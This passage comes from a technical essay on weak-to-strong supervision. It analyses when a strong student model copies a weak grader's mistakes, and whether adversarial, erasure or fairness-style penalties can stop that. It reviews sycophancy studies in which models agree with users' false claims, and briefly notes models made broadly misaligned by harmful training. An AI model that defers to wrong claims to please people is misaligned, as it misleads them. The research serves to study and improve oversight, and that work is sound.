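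Beliefs also seem harder to locate reliably than the truth. *Brittle Minds, Fixable Activations* (Bortoletto, Ruhdorfer and colleagues, 2024) probed 12 models for what was true in a story and what a character believed. Even the smallest model reached 95% accuracy on the truth. Accuracy on the character's belief depended much more on size and fine-tuning, and was around 80% for the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 and 60% for a Pythia model of similar size. Probes trained on shuffled labels stayed at chance, so the Llama results weren't just overfitting. But adding a few random tokens or an irrelevant statement to the prompt lowered accuracy on beliefs, while accuracy on the truth stayed at about 95% or higher. An eraser fitted to one prompt about a supervisor's belief might miss the same belief when the prompt changes.

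Steele, Wen and Han (2026), in *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot*, give the most detailed account of how the separation works. They used prompts like "Anna believes the cup is blue. In reality the cup is red" and asked either about Anna's belief or about the cup. They looked for small subspaces of the activations that controlled the answer, by copying part of the model's state from one prompt into another. They found two kinds:

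- A *value slot*, at the word for the color, holds the color itself. A subspace trained to control answers about Anna's belief controlled answers about reality 87–95% as well, across three models.
- A *router*, at the end of the question, selects whether the answer comes from Anna's belief or from reality. Belief and reality have separate routers.

If a student stored its supervisor's beliefs this way, erasing the value slot would also damage its access to the truth. The router is a more promising target. When Steele and colleagues deleted the belief router in OLMo-2-7B, the share of belief questions that the model answered with the believed color fell from 95.6% to 0, and its answers shifted toward the true color. A student without its router might also fall back on the truth, but the information about the supervisor would still be there. In one model, a linear probe at the color word perfectly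 distinguished colors in the belief clause from colors in the reality clause, even though the value slot did not use that distinction. An audit that tested only whether the information was readable would therefore fail a student even if the edit had fixed its behavior.

A model may also not store the belief anywhere until a question requires it. *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (2025) describes a mechanism in which the model, when asked what a character thinks, goes back to what that character saw. If an eraser removes the belief at an early layer, later layers could recompute it from the story.

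### When the other agent makes a claim

Research on sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with its user, comes closer to the problem of E because the user can be wrong. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (Vennemeyer, Duong et al., 2025) tested models on prompts in which the user claims, for example, that 18 − 12 is 5, and kept only questions that the model could answer correctly without the claim. In the early layers of Qwen3-30B, the directions for agreement with correct claims and agreement with wrong claims were almost the same. By the middle layers, a linear score separated the two kinds of agreement with an AUROC above 0.97. Steering along the direction for agreement with wrong claims made such agreement more common but barely affected agreement with correct claims.

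So a model can represent something close to E even when its answers look the same in both cases, as long as it knows the truth and the claim is in the prompt. But one direction may not cover every kind of deference. *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (Baez, Karny and Pataranutaporn, 2026) trained probes to detect when a model gives in on a factual claim, then tested them on cases where it gives in on an opinion. The AUROC was 0.91 in Gemma-3-12B but only 0.61 in Llama-3.1-8B. Erasing the factual direction in Llama would probably leave much of its deference on opinions intact.

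Unlike all these models, weakly supervised students usually get prompts that contain a proof and don't mention the grader. A student could therefore learn to accept polished proofs without representing anyone's beliefs. Belief erasure would then have nothing to remove, and the student would still make the mistake.

The student's representation of the truth might also change during training. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) trained models to speak as historical figures, then used a truth probe to score false claims that the figure would have believed. The scores were scaled so that the average false statement was 0 and the average true one was 1. In Llama 3.3 70B, ordinary fine-tuning on 300 examples per character raised the scores of these claims by only 0.05, while a more thorough method of character training raised them by 0.12.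 In models that had become broadly misaligned from harmful training data, scores for false claims about historical atrocities rose by 0.28. A student might similarly keep the truth separate from the supervisor's view after light training but merge the two after heavier training. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models*, Mallen and Belrose (2023) could still read the truth from models they had trained to make systematic errors whenever a particular name appeared.

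Even a clear representation of a belief may have little influence on what a model does. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) notes that models do not always act on their correct predictions of what someone thinks.

### Choosing with and without trusted labels

A developer with one supervisor and no trusted labels has no good choice of fact to remove. The supervisor's identity is the same for every label, so removing it does nothing. Removing W or the supervisor's beliefs outright also removes true information, and E is unavailable without trusted labels. Separating the supervisor's mistakes from its knowledge requires an assumption beyond the data, such as that the student learns the truth before it learns the mistakes. With several supervisors, identity becomes a reasonable choice if they mostly make different mistakes, but confirming this also requires trusted labels.

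A few hundred trusted labels are enough to learn what kind of errors the supervisor makes. Hossain and colleagues recommend using a small trusted set to estimate judges' accuracy and find the mistakes they share, and *Beyond Consensus* uses one to correct for judges' leniency. With 150 valid and 150 invalid proofs, a grader like Claude Opus 4.8 would make about 5 errors on the valid proofs and 93 on the invalid ones, which is an obvious difference. But a mildly lenient grader might make 24 errors on the valid proofs and 36 on the invalid ones, and that difference could easily be chance.

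When two supervisors disagree on a yes-or-no question, one of them must be wrong, so their disagreements show where to look for errors. For the two 80% accurate graders whose errors have a correlation of 0.21, each grader is wrong in half of the disagreements. Collecting 100 trusted labels on those proofs would therefore reveal about 50 of a given grader's errors, compared with 20 on randomly chosen proofs. It would reveal none of the errors that both graders make, so some of the labels should go to proofs chosen at random.

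With thousands of trusted labels, a developer can train an adversary that receives both S and Y, or erase W within each value of Y. The penalty then at least pushes in the right direction, but it must still be strong enough to outweigh the imitating student's better fit to the weak labels. The developer could also simply train the student on the trusted labels, so a penalty is worthwhile only if it produces a better student than that training would.

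## When fitting weak labels conflicts with hiding their errors

A student that imitates its supervisor fits the weak labels better, so a penalty has to outweigh that advantage. For an ideal adversary, the required strength follows from a short information-theoretic argument.

The calculation uses two quantities, both in bits. The conditional entropy H(W | S) is the uncertainty about W that remains once S is known. It is also the lowest cross-entropy loss on the weak labels that any prediction based on S can reach. (The entropy function H is unrelated to the representation H.) The mutual information I(S; W) = H(W) − H(W | S) is the amount by which knowing S reduces the uncertainty about W.

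The example again uses equal numbers of valid and invalid proofs and the grader that misjudges 20% of each. The student can learn the features that the grader's mistakes depend on. S is a plain verdict, and the loss is calculated as if the student attaches the best possible probability to it, so a truthful student predicts an 80% chance of "accept" for every valid proof.

| Student | Loss on weak labels, $H(W \mid S)$ | Information about W, $I(S; W)$ | Information about W beyond Y, $I(S; W \mid Y)$ |
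|---|---|---|---|
| Gives every proof the same verdict | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Truthful | 0.72 | 0.28 | 0 |
| Copies a random half of the grader's errors | 0.47 | 0.53 | 0.27 |
| Imitating | 0 | 1 | 0.72 |

### Penalizing all information about the label

Suppose the adversary predicts W from S alone. Since H(W | S) equals H(W) − I(S; W), the student's objective is

$$H(W \mid S) + \lambda I(S; W) = H(W) - (1 - \lambda)\, I(S; W).$$

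This is the same factor of 1 − λ as when the adversary and the label predictor had identical losses, and again it only determines whether the student learns W or hides it. At λ = 0.5, the imitating student scores 0.50, the truthful one 0.86 and the constant one 1, so imitation is optimal. At λ = 2, the scores are 2, 1.28 and 1, so the constant student is optimal. A student could keep some of the truth while hiding W completely, but the objective does not reward this.

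Tuning λ cannot produce a compromise between fitting the weak labels and hiding their errors. Kolchinsky, Tracey and Van Kuyk (2018), in *Caveats for information bottleneck in deterministic scenarios*, found the same problem in the information bottleneck, a method that compresses an input while keeping what predicts a target. When the input determines the target, the same solution is optimal for every trade-off setting between 0 and 1, and a range of solutions tie at exactly 1.

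Kolchinsky and colleagues propose another objective that reaches the points in between. It wouldn't help here, because they also show that each of those points has a trivial solution, which copies the target some of the time and outputs a constant otherwise. A student that copied the grader on a random 28% of proofs and abstained on the rest would carry 0.28 bits about W, exactly as much as the truthful student. A penalty that measures only the amount of information about W would therefore be the same for both students.

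### Penalizing only what the truth leaves unexplained

Now give the adversary Y as well, so that the penalty covers only what S adds to Y. The objective becomes

$$J = H(W \mid S) + \lambda I(S; W \mid Y).$$

Learning Y in addition to S can't increase anyone's uncertainty about W, so

$$H(W \mid S) \;\ge\; H(W \mid S, Y) = H(W \mid Y) - I(S; W \mid Y).$$

Substituting this into the objective gives

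$$J \;\ge\; H(W \mid Y) + (\lambda - 1)\, I(S; W \mid Y).$$

If λ is above 1, the last term can't be negative, so no student scores below H(W | Y), which is 0.72 bits for this grader. The truthful student reaches this minimum, with a loss of 0.72 bits and no penalty.

If λ is below 1, the last term lowers the bound. Since I(S; W | Y) can be at most H(W | Y), the lowest possible score is λH(W | Y), or 0.72λ. The imitating student reaches this score because its loss is zero and its penalty is 0.72λ.

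At λ = 1, the two students tie at 0.72. The student between them, which copies half of the errors, does worse, with a score of 0.74.

Above the threshold, S determines the true label Y for every optimal student. The bound is exact only if neither S nor Y contains information about W that the other lacks. Because the grader accepts valid and invalid proofs at different rates, this is possible only if S determines Y.

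The threshold doesn't depend on how often or in which direction the supervisor errs. For the earlier grader, which accepts every valid proof and half of the invalid ones, H(W | Y) is 0.40 bits. A student that reports the truth then has a loss of 0.40, and one that imitates the supervisor has a loss of 0.40λ.

The first inequality contains neither λ nor an adversary, so it applies to every training method. A student that reveals little about W beyond what the true answers reveal must fit the weak labels badly. If its loss is 0.5 bits, it must reveal at least 0.22 bits about the grader's errors to someone who knows the true answers.

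This also gives a warning sign, because a student whose loss on *new* weak labels falls below H(W | Y) has learned some of the supervisor's mistakes. For this grader, the threshold is 0.50 nats, the unit in which training software usually reports losses. Computing it requires only an estimate of how often the supervisor errs on each kind of proof. A loss above the threshold doesn't rule out copied mistakes, because a student can copy some and predict the other labels poorly.

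### What the calculation assumes

The labels have to be informative. If the grader accepted valid and invalid proofs equally often, a constant answer would score as well as the truth. With the 80% accurate grader, the truth scores 0.28 bits better than the constant answer. With a 55% accurate grader, the margin is less than 0.01 bits, and small flaws in training could easily cancel it.

The student also has to be able to compute Y. If it can copy the grader but can't tell which proofs are valid, raising λ above 1 doesn't make it report the truth. Full imitation still scores better than a constant answer until λ reaches about 1.39, and with a strong enough penalty the student does best by ignoring the proofs.

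Even an optimal student may need a cutoff other than 50%, because its output predicts the supervisor's label. In the grading test described earlier, Claude Opus 4.8 accepted 96.4% of valid proofs and 62.1% of invalid ones. A truthful student of that grader would give "accept" a probability of about 96% for a valid proof and 62% for an invalid one, so a 50% cutoff would classify every proof as valid. Trusted labels would show where to put the cutoff.

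The derivation also assumes unlimited data, so that entropies describe new proofs as well as the training set, and an adversary that extracts everything S contains. A real adversary's loss is at least H(W | S, Y), so the information it extracts is at most the true amount. *On Variational Bounds of Mutual Information* (2019) traces this kind of lower bound to Barber and Agakov (2003). If the adversary extracts only a share r of the imitating student's information, the threshold for λ rises from 1 to 1/r. For example, λ must be above 2 if the adversary extracts half of the information, and if it extracts none, the penalty can't favor truth at any λ.

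The adversary may miss information that is present. This is a minor worry for a plain verdict, since an adversary that receives S and Y has only four combinations to learn. It is the method's main weakness for an internal representation, where the student can scramble the information. *Invariant Representations without Adversarial Training* (2018) suggests training adversaries for longer to bring them closer to the ideal. That helps if the adversary is undertrained, but it can't show that the adversary has found everything. *Separating Measurement Failures from Defence Failures in Split Language-Model Privacy* (2026) treats near-zero estimates of leaked information as failures to detect a leak that may still exist.

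*Bottlenecks CLUB* (2022) notes that reducing a leak requires an *upper* bound, and derives one from the total information a representation keeps about its input. But for the balanced grader, Y and W each take exactly 1 bit per proof, so a limit on total information tight enough to exclude the grader's verdict would also exclude the truth.

### Replacing the truth with a guess

The penalty stops working if the student's own output S replaces Y to avoid collecting trusted labels. It becomes I(S; W | S), which is zero for every student because S adds no information about W once S is known. Only the loss on the weak labels remains, and imitation minimizes it.

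A separate guess Ŷ, perhaps from another model or an earlier version of the student, avoids this. But the derivation doesn't depend on Y being true, so with Ŷ in its place and λ above 1, the optimal student reproduces Ŷ, including any of the supervisor's mistakes that Ŷ contains. If Ŷ is 90% accurate, the student will be too. The penalty therefore can't improve on the guess, at least in the ideal case.

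Collecting more unlabeled proofs won't show which guess to trust. Li and Cai construct two worlds with identical inputs, labels from both supervisors and resulting students, but different true answers. A student trained on the first supervisor's labels does worse than that supervisor in one world and better in the other. Any method without trusted labels must get this comparison wrong at least half the time in one of them. In a simpler version with the proof grader, the same proofs and grades could occur whether polished proofs are always valid or some are invalid.

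*Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization* (2025) shows, in a statistical model, that fitting a mixture of biased source data and biased weak labels usually fails to recover the truth, even with unlimited data.

A method needs some further assumption about how mistakes differ from correct labels. *Find, Count and Fix Wrong Labels from a Trained Model* (2026) uses the direction of each example's gradient, which describes how training on that example would change the model. After a model had fitted at least 99% of its wrong labels, this signal separated wrong labels from right ones with an AUROC of 0.94–0.96, without any clean labels. If it worked as well on a weak supervisor's labels, it could replace many trusted labels. It would probably work less well on systematic mistakes, because once a student has learned a rule such as "accept polished proofs", a wrong label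 that follows the rule may look like a correct one.

### Why subtracting the truth is not enough

Even with Y available, a penalty has to use it correctly. An intuitive choice is to compare the student's errors with the supervisor's and penalize the size of

$$\operatorname{Cov}(S - Y,\; W - Y).$$

This works for plain verdicts, since a truthful student makes no errors. But a student trained on weak labels normally outputs a probability. With "valid" and "accept" coded as +1 and their opposites as −1, the average grade is 0.6 for valid proofs and −0.6 for invalid ones. A truthful student that is calibrated to the labels therefore outputs S = 0.6Y, and the penalty charges it

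$$\operatorname{Cov}(-0.4Y,\; W - Y) = -0.4\,(0.6 - 1) = 0.16.$$

Hedging makes the student's output too low on valid proofs and too high on invalid ones. The grader's mistakes happen to be in the same directions, but the student has not copied them.

Measuring the covariance between S and W separately among valid and invalid proofs avoids the charge, because 0.6Y doesn't vary within either group. The two penalties compare as follows:

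| Student's output | Charge for correlated residuals | Charge within each value of Y |
|---|---|---|
| Y | 0 | 0 |
| 0.6Y | 0.16 | 0 |
| 0.2Y where the grader was right, Y where it was wrong | 0 | 0.26 |
| W | 0.80 | 0.64 |

The third student gives the correct verdict everywhere, but its confidence reveals every mistake the grader made. The residual penalty doesn't detect this because W − Y is zero wherever the grader was right, so the penalty depends only on the proofs the grader got wrong. It is zero when the student is fully confident in the true answer on all of those proofs. In effect, the penalty trains the student on true answers for them, which may be useful but doesn't hide anything about the supervisor.

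Woodworth, Gunasekar and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Non-Discriminatory Predictors*, offer a condition that repairs the subtraction. They call it equalized correlations:

$$\operatorname{Cov}(S, W)\operatorname{Var}(Y) = \operatorname{Cov}(S, Y)\operatorname{Cov}(Y, W).$$

For S = 0.6Y, both sides are 0.36. In the example, the repair subtracts 0.6Y instead of Y from the grader's label, which leaves only the part of the label that Y doesn't predict. For linear models this is a single linear constraint, so it is easy to train with.

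Equalized correlations is a weaker condition than checking each group, because it averages over the groups. Consider an internal feature that is +1 where the grader was right and −1 where it was wrong. Its covariance with W is 0.64 among valid proofs and −0.64 among invalid ones. These average to zero, so the feature satisfies equalized correlations even though it records every mistake.

### The same condition in fairness research

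The conditional penalty is zero exactly when S and W are independent given Y. This condition is equality of odds, also called equalized odds or separation, with W in place of a protected attribute such as gender. In Woodworth and colleagues' loan example, a lender must wrongly refuse the same share of men and women among people who would repay, and wrongly approve the same share among people who wouldn't. It may still approve one group more often if that group repays more often.

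In the grader example, separation means that, among valid proofs, the student accepts the same share of those the grader accepted as of those the grader rejected. The same must hold among invalid proofs. A student that accepts every valid proof and no invalid ones meets this condition. Conditional erasure with TC-LEACE enforces the linear part of this condition on representations, as He and colleagues note.

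The comparison also shows why weak supervision is harder. Fairness researchers usually treat the training labels as the truth, so a perfect predictor has both the lowest loss and no penalty. *FairBalance* (2021) observes that researchers almost always apply equalized odds where true labels are available.

Woodworth and colleagues give a good reason to act during training instead of correcting the verdicts afterward. In a version of their example, a protected attribute matches the truth 95% of the time and another feature matches it 90% of the time. A learner trained only for accuracy uses the attribute alone. Any later correction that satisfies separation must discard the learner's verdicts, which leaves a coin flip, although the other feature would have satisfied separation with 90% accuracy. A perfectly imitating student is in the same position. Its verdict is W, so no rule applied to the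 verdict can recover the truth without W, and the repair has to use what the student still represents internally.

An adversary on the internal representation can cover everything that later layers do with it. *Learning Adversarially Fair and Transferable Representations* (2018) proves that if an optimal adversary also receives Y, its success limits how far any classifier built on that representation can violate equalized odds. The guarantee again requires an optimal adversary. Zhang and colleagues show that if the adversary is a linear regression, an analogous result rules out only a linear relationship between S and the protected attribute once Y is known.

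### Spending trusted labels on a penalty or on training

When the adversary is ideal and λ is above 1, the optimal student is S = Y. Training directly on true answers has the same optimum, so the two methods can differ only in how close they come to it with a limited number of trusted labels.

Direct training is a fairly strong baseline. Mallen and Belrose (2024), in *Balancing Label Quantity and Quality for Scalable Elicitation*, trained Llama-3 8B on yes-or-no language tasks with labels from a much smaller model, then continued training on true labels. They set the price of a true label at $1 and that of a weak one at $0.10, and looked for the best way to divide each budget. The results, averaged over three datasets, were:

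| Budget | Best share of weak labels | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| $17 | 100% | 60% |
| $65 | 100% | 70% |
| $257 | 90% | 77% |
| $1,025 | 30% | 82% |
| $4,097 | 0% | 87% |

With a budget of $257, the best mixture is roughly 1,200 weak labels and 135 true ones. Any benefit from a penalty would have to appear at middle budgets like this one, because projects with smaller budgets have almost no trusted labels to give the adversary, and projects with larger budgets can do without the weak labels. Using the student's uncertainty to choose which examples to label raised accuracy at $257 from 77% to 79%, but adding a loss that rewards confidence didn't help.

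A penalty may help less with stronger students, which seem to need fewer true labels. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, 1,024 true labels didn't reliably bring out what Llama-3 8B knew, but 256 brought out most of what the 70B version knew. GPT-4o-mini reached 92% accuracy with 10, though Mallen and Belrose caution that OpenAI's training of that model could partly explain its result. The models also already knew most of the answers on these tasks, and trusted labels may help less on tasks that are hard for the student.

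A penalty could still work better than training the student directly on trusted labels if the supervisor's mistakes are simpler than the task. A few hundred trusted labels might be enough to teach an adversary that a grader accepts polished proofs, but too few to teach a student much about checking proofs. There is a similar trade-off in Li and Cai's theory of linear students with Gaussian data, which uses trusted labels only to set each supervisor's weight. Suppose the trusted labels have a noise variance of 1, the task has an effective dimension of 1,000, and the best weighting of five supervisors leaves an excess error of 0.5. Training on the weighted weak labels then gives a lower error than training on trusted labels alone until there are about 2,000 trusted labels. Nobody appears to have run the corresponding comparison for a penalty on a language model.

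The penalty also has to work on proofs outside the trusted set. Once the student gives the true answer on every trusted proof, S equals Y on those proofs and the conditional penalty is zero, even if the student imitates the grader everywhere else. A large student can reach zero penalty by memorizing a few hundred proofs.

Fairness experiments show this happening. *FRAPPE* (2023) tested a penalty on unequal false positive rates in a census dataset, using group labels for only 0.1% of the training data, probably a few dozen people. The gap soon vanished on the training data but kept growing on the test data. Beutel, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Data Decisions and Theoretical Implications when Adversarially Learning Fair Representations*, had more success on census data. Their adversary was trained on only 500 people, or 1.5% of the training set, and still made a significant difference to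 fairness in most cases. But their network had one hidden layer of 128 units, and a modern language model could memorize 500 examples far more easily.

Wald, Yona and colleagues (2022), in *Malign Overfitting*, prove that the danger is more general. In some problems with more dimensions than examples, every method that makes a linear classifier fit its training data perfectly, with some margin to spare, relies on a misleading feature, and the classifier's worst-case error is very likely to be at least 50%. A two-stage method that doesn't require a perfect fit succeeds on the same problems. This suggests stopping a penalized student's training before it fits all the trusted labels, and holding some of them out to check the penalty.

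A third use of trusted labels is to decide which weak labels to keep. In *Trust Functions*, Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi (2026) trained a small network to predict from the weak supervisor's internal state whether its answer was correct, then trained students only on the highest-scoring answers. On five question-answering benchmarks, a 13-billion-parameter OLMo 2 student averaged 74.7% with randomly chosen weak labels, 80.9% with the filtered ones and 81.2% with true labels. The trusted labels came from a different benchmark, so the method needed none for the target questions.

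Filtering reduces the conflict by removing wrong labels. If it cut the proof grader's error rate from 20% to 2% in both directions, the gain from imitating the grader would fall from 0.72 to 0.14 bits. When Uzunoğlu and colleagues filtered one supervisor's answers to general-knowledge questions, 98% of the answers they kept were correct. On a set of olympiad-level mathematics problems the figure was 69%, and the filters worked less well when the task format changed, for example from multiple-choice questions to chess puzzles.

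## Experiments with adversarially trained models

The threshold for λ depends on how much a real adversary can extract, and only experiments can determine that. In most of these experiments the network learned from correct labels, but in two the labels contained mistakes, which is closer to weak supervision.

### Crowd workers with different habits

The closest precedent is the 2018 experiment in which Yang and colleagues trained a network to find names in Chinese text. In one dataset, 43 students marked person and song names in 16,948 chatbot sentences, three students per sentence. In two smaller datasets, five students marked brands, products and similar terms in about 2,300 product titles and 2,300 shopping queries. Experts labeled the test sentences, so the scores measure correctness rather than agreement with the students.

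The network reads each sentence with two LSTMs, an older kind of network that processes text one character at a time. Both pass their results to the part that marks the names. The adversary receives the output of only one LSTM, together with a student's labels, and predicts which student gave them. Gradient reversal trains that LSTM to make the adversary's predictions worse. The second LSTM can learn anything that helps predict the students' labels, including their mistakes.

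The table compares this network with an ordinary one that has a single LSTM and no adversary. Kappa measures agreement between the students, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. F1 combines the share of marked names that are correct with the share of real names that the network finds.

| Text | Kappa | F1, ordinary network | F1, with adversary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot sentences | 0.60 | 84.91 | 85.99 |
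| Product titles | 0.74 | 73.91 | 75.15 |
| Shopping queries | 0.75 | 69.15 | 71.53 |

A network can learn a task from noisy labels while training against an adversary that predicts who labeled each sentence, and it may even do slightly better. It is less clear that hiding the labeler's identity caused the gain. The ordinary network is smaller, and Yang and colleagues did not test the larger one with the adversary switched off, or check whether the penalized LSTM still revealed who had labeled a sentence. If the adversary helped by removing personal quirks, the gain should probably have been largest on the chatbot dataset, where the students disagreed most, but it was smallest there. However, that dataset is also much larger than the other two, and any kind of regularization tends to help more when data is scarce.

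The experiment reveals very little about the kinds of errors, because F1 counts every mistake the same way, whether it resembles one student's habit or a misunderstanding they all shared. Yang and colleagues give an example of a sentence that all three students mislabeled and the network labeled correctly, but it came from the training set, and other students may have labeled the same name correctly elsewhere.

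### Mistakes from an incomplete database

Hao and colleagues came closer to targeting errors. Their adversary is trained to distinguish sentences that the database probably mislabeled from sentences with a relation label. The full method scored 45.5 on a measure that combines precision and recall, compared with 43.7 without gradient reversal. However, the version without gradient reversal also left out the suspect sentences, so the full method's additional training data could explain the difference. Three annotators checked 500 of the new labels in which the model was most confident and found 87% correct.

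The test labels came from the same incomplete database. When Hao and colleagues dropped 6,468 suspect sentences from the test set, the score rose from 45.5 to 54.6, while dropping the same number at random raised it by only 0.4. Some of the larger rise probably occurred because a similar network chose which sentences to drop. The result still illustrates a danger for weak-to-strong experiments, where a student tested on weak labels loses points whenever it corrects its supervisor.

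### An adversary at chance and an attacker above it

In *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, Elazar and Goldberg (2018) tested whether information is gone when an adversary fails to find it. They trained a small LSTM on more than 160,000 tweets to predict either a tweet's sentiment or whether it mentioned another user. They also trained an adversary to predict the tweeter's race, gender or age from the LSTM's representation. The race labels were estimates based on location and wording. They balanced the data so that guessing would be right half the time.

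During training, the adversary's accuracy fell to about 50%. Elazar and Goldberg then froze the network and trained an attacker on the same tweets. The attacker was a new classifier with the same architecture as the adversary.

| Task and hidden attribute | Attacker's accuracy, no adversarial training | Attacker's accuracy after it | Task accuracy before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment, race | 64.5% | 56.0% | 67.4%, 64.7% |
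| Mentions, race | 71.5% | 63.1% | 81.2%, 81.5% |
| Mentions, gender | 60.1% | 58.5% | 77.5%, 75.6% |
| Mentions, age | 59.4% | 57.3% | 74.7%, 72.5% |

Adversarial training removed some of the information, but much less than the adversary's score suggested, probably because the adversary has to keep up with a changing network while the attacker gets a fixed one. Memorization doesn't explain the gap, since attackers also reached accuracies of up to 64.3% on tweets the adversary had trained on. Tweets that attackers consistently got right contained rarer words, which may have appeared too few times for training to neutralize them.

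Stronger adversaries helped only sometimes:

- **Size.** Enlarging the adversary's hidden layer from 300 units to as many as 8,000 did not reduce leakage of race in the sentiment task. The best size was 8,000 for gender and 500 for age.
- **Weight.** Raising λ from 1 to 3 increased the attacker's accuracy on race from 56.0% to 60.2%. At 5, the network failed to learn sentiment at all.
- **Number.** Five adversaries lowered the attacker's accuracy on race to 54.8%, but two raised it to 57.4%. With ten, the network could not learn the task.

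Weak supervision more closely resembles another of their tests, in which race and sentiment were correlated. The attacker still trained on balanced data, so it couldn't simply infer race from sentiment. Its accuracy at predicting race was 73.5% without adversarial training and 60.6% with it. Every larger adversary left more information about race than the original one did. Using five adversaries lowered the attacker's accuracy to 58.6%, but it also lowered sentiment accuracy to 71.5%, from 76.8% with a single adversary.

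*Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes Revisited* (Barrett, Kementchedjhieva and colleagues, 2019), a follow-up that Elazar co-wrote, repeated the gender and age experiments and tested the attackers on tweets, blogs and reviews from other collections. Accuracy was close to 50% in most cases, even for the network trained without an adversary. The attackers had apparently learned patterns specific to one collection of tweets. Barrett and colleagues did not retest race, for which the original leakage was often larger. Likewise, if an attacker on a student detects the grader's errors only on the proofs it was trained on, it may have learned a coincidence, so it needs to be tested on new proofs.

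### When the hidden information predicts the answer

The correlation between a supervisor's labels and the truth is also a problem for adversarial training. *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* (Kumar, Tan and Sharma, 2022) shows that adversarial removal can fail even if the network stores the unwanted information in a simple, separate form.

Kumar and colleagues assume a frozen representation in which some features describe the task and others describe the concept to be removed. A trainable linear layer combines these features, and a linear classifier and a linear adversary both use its output. A clean layer would use only the task features. They prove that, if the concept agrees with the right answer on the hardest examples, some layer that mixes in concept features gives the classifier a larger margin than the clean layer does, so it separates the two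 answers more widely. The adversary is equally accurate with either layer. Under further conditions, the mixed layer also scores better on the full adversarial objective, so training favors it.

Their experiments used RoBERTa, a language model from 2019, and varied how often the concept matched the answer. To measure whether a classifier relied on the concept, they tested it on examples where the two disagree:

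$$\text{spuriousness} = \left|1 - \frac{\text{accuracy where concept and answer disagree}}{\text{a clean classifier's accuracy on the same examples}}\right|.$$

If the concept is W and the answer is Y, those are exactly the proofs that the grader got wrong. A student that imitates the grader perfectly gets none of them right and scores 1.

One task was to decide whether a sentence contradicts another, and the concept was the presence of words like "never", which often signal a contradiction. Adversarial training lowered the score on this task but left it well above 0. It made no significant difference on two tweet datasets. When Kumar and colleagues started from a classifier that did not rely on the concept, adversarial training made the classifier rely on it from the seventh iteration on.

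The adversary's accuracy was a poor guide to how much supervisor information a student had kept. It tended to level off near the rate at which the concept matched the answer, because the task features alone suffice to reach that rate. With the 80% accurate grader, an adversary can predict W 80% of the time from the correct answer alone, so an accuracy of 80% is consistent with both a truthful student and one that has kept some of the grader's mistakes.

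Iterative nullspace projection (INLP) did even more damage. On the contradiction task, it eventually reduced clean classifiers to random guessing whenever the concept and the answer were correlated. The usual precaution is to stop early, but this could leave a classifier more reliant on the concept. In a synthetic task where the concept matched the answer 80% of the time, the classifier relied on the concept more when its accuracy began to drop than it had at the start.

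### Hiding the attribute with and without the answer

Kumar and colleagues' adversary did not receive the right answer, so their results concern the unconditional penalty. *Is invariance all you need for algorithmic fairness?* (Parikh, Petersen and colleagues, 2026) compares hiding all information about an attribute with hiding only the information about it that remains once the right answer is known. Its main experiments use normalizing flows, networks that map different groups onto a common distribution, instead of adversaries, so the comparison is more useful for deciding which information to hide than for choosing a method of hiding it.

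In one experiment, the task was to predict from Dutch census data whether someone had a high-level occupation while hiding their sex. Parikh and colleagues removed half of the women in such occupations from the data, which left 20% of the remaining women and 62% of the men in them. The first three columns of numbers are AUROCs, and the last is the gap between men's and women's error rates.

| What the method hides | Predicting occupation | Predicting sex | Predicting sex among people with the same answer | Gap in error rates |
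|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.90 | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.05 |
| Sex | 0.71 | 0.52 | 0.79 | 0.31 |
| Sex, given the answer | 0.89 | 0.68 | 0.56 | 0.03 |

Hiding sex altogether brought the ordinary probe almost to chance, but the probe within each group did slightly better than before. The covariance equation predicts this conflict for linear erasure. The conditional version removed most of the information about sex within each group and barely reduced accuracy, but it used the correct label for every training example.

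The conditional method also worked when the mix of answers changed. Parikh and colleagues trained on data in which men and women had equal rates of high-level occupations, then tested on data with increasingly unequal rates. The conditional method kept the gap in error rates small, while the unconditional method lost the property it was supposed to enforce. A student's inputs may likewise include many more invalid proofs in use than in training.

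### Predicting where the model succeeds

The methods so far need someone to name the information to be hidden. Orgad and Belinkov (2022), in *BLIND*, avoid this by training a detector to predict, from the main model's representation, whether the main model will get an example right. Their reasoning is that if a simple classifier can predict this without knowing the right answer, the main model is probably using a shortcut. Each example's loss is then multiplied by

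$$(1 - p)^\gamma,$$

where p is the probability that the detector gave to what actually happened, success or failure, and γ sets the strength. No gradient passes from the detector to the main model, so this is reweighting and not adversarial training. Orgad and Belinkov had tried adversarial training at the start of the project and found it "highly unstable and impractical".

The experiments tested the method on BERT, a 2018 language model, in two tasks. In predicting sentiment, the method reduced a measure of the racial gap in correct predictions from 0.267 to 0.240, while a version that used race labels reduced it to 0.124. In predicting occupations from biographies, the corresponding gender gap did not shrink, although some other measures of bias improved.

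The detector was 76% accurate for sentiment and 85% for occupations. A detector that always predicted success would have done nearly as well, because the main model was right on about 76% of the sentiment test examples and 83% of the occupation ones. The detector recognized only 22% of the main model's failures on sentiment and 33% on occupations.

This weakness would matter more with weak labels, because "success" would mean agreeing with the supervisor. Suppose a student is still truthful early in training, so it agrees with the proof grader on 800 of 1,000 proofs. A detector that has learned only this overall rate gives every proof an 80% chance of success. With γ = 1, proofs where the two agree get a weight of 0.2, and those where they disagree get 0.8. The grader's 200 mistakes now carry half the total weight instead of a fifth, which pushes the student toward imitation. A detector that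 identified confident wrong proofs would lower their weight, but it would have to predict failures much better than Orgad and Belinkov's did.

### Adversarial training in 2026

Recent experiments with newer models and other kinds of data show a similar pattern. *Causally Disentangled Contrastive Learning for Multilingual Speaker Embeddings* (2026) used gradient reversal to hide gender, age and accent in a system that recognizes speakers by voice. Raising λ from 0.2 to 0.5 hid more from linear probes but lowered the system's AUROC for recognizing speakers from 0.83 to 0.78. Nonlinear probes could still recover some of the information. Parikh and colleagues tried an adversary and two other methods on chest X-rays, and none removed all the demographic information.

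Parikh and colleagues suggest that earlier studies may have reported benefits because their methods failed to remove everything, and that partial removal acts as regularization. Barrett and colleagues had suggested something similar about one of their own results. Partial removal could also explain Yang and colleagues' gains.

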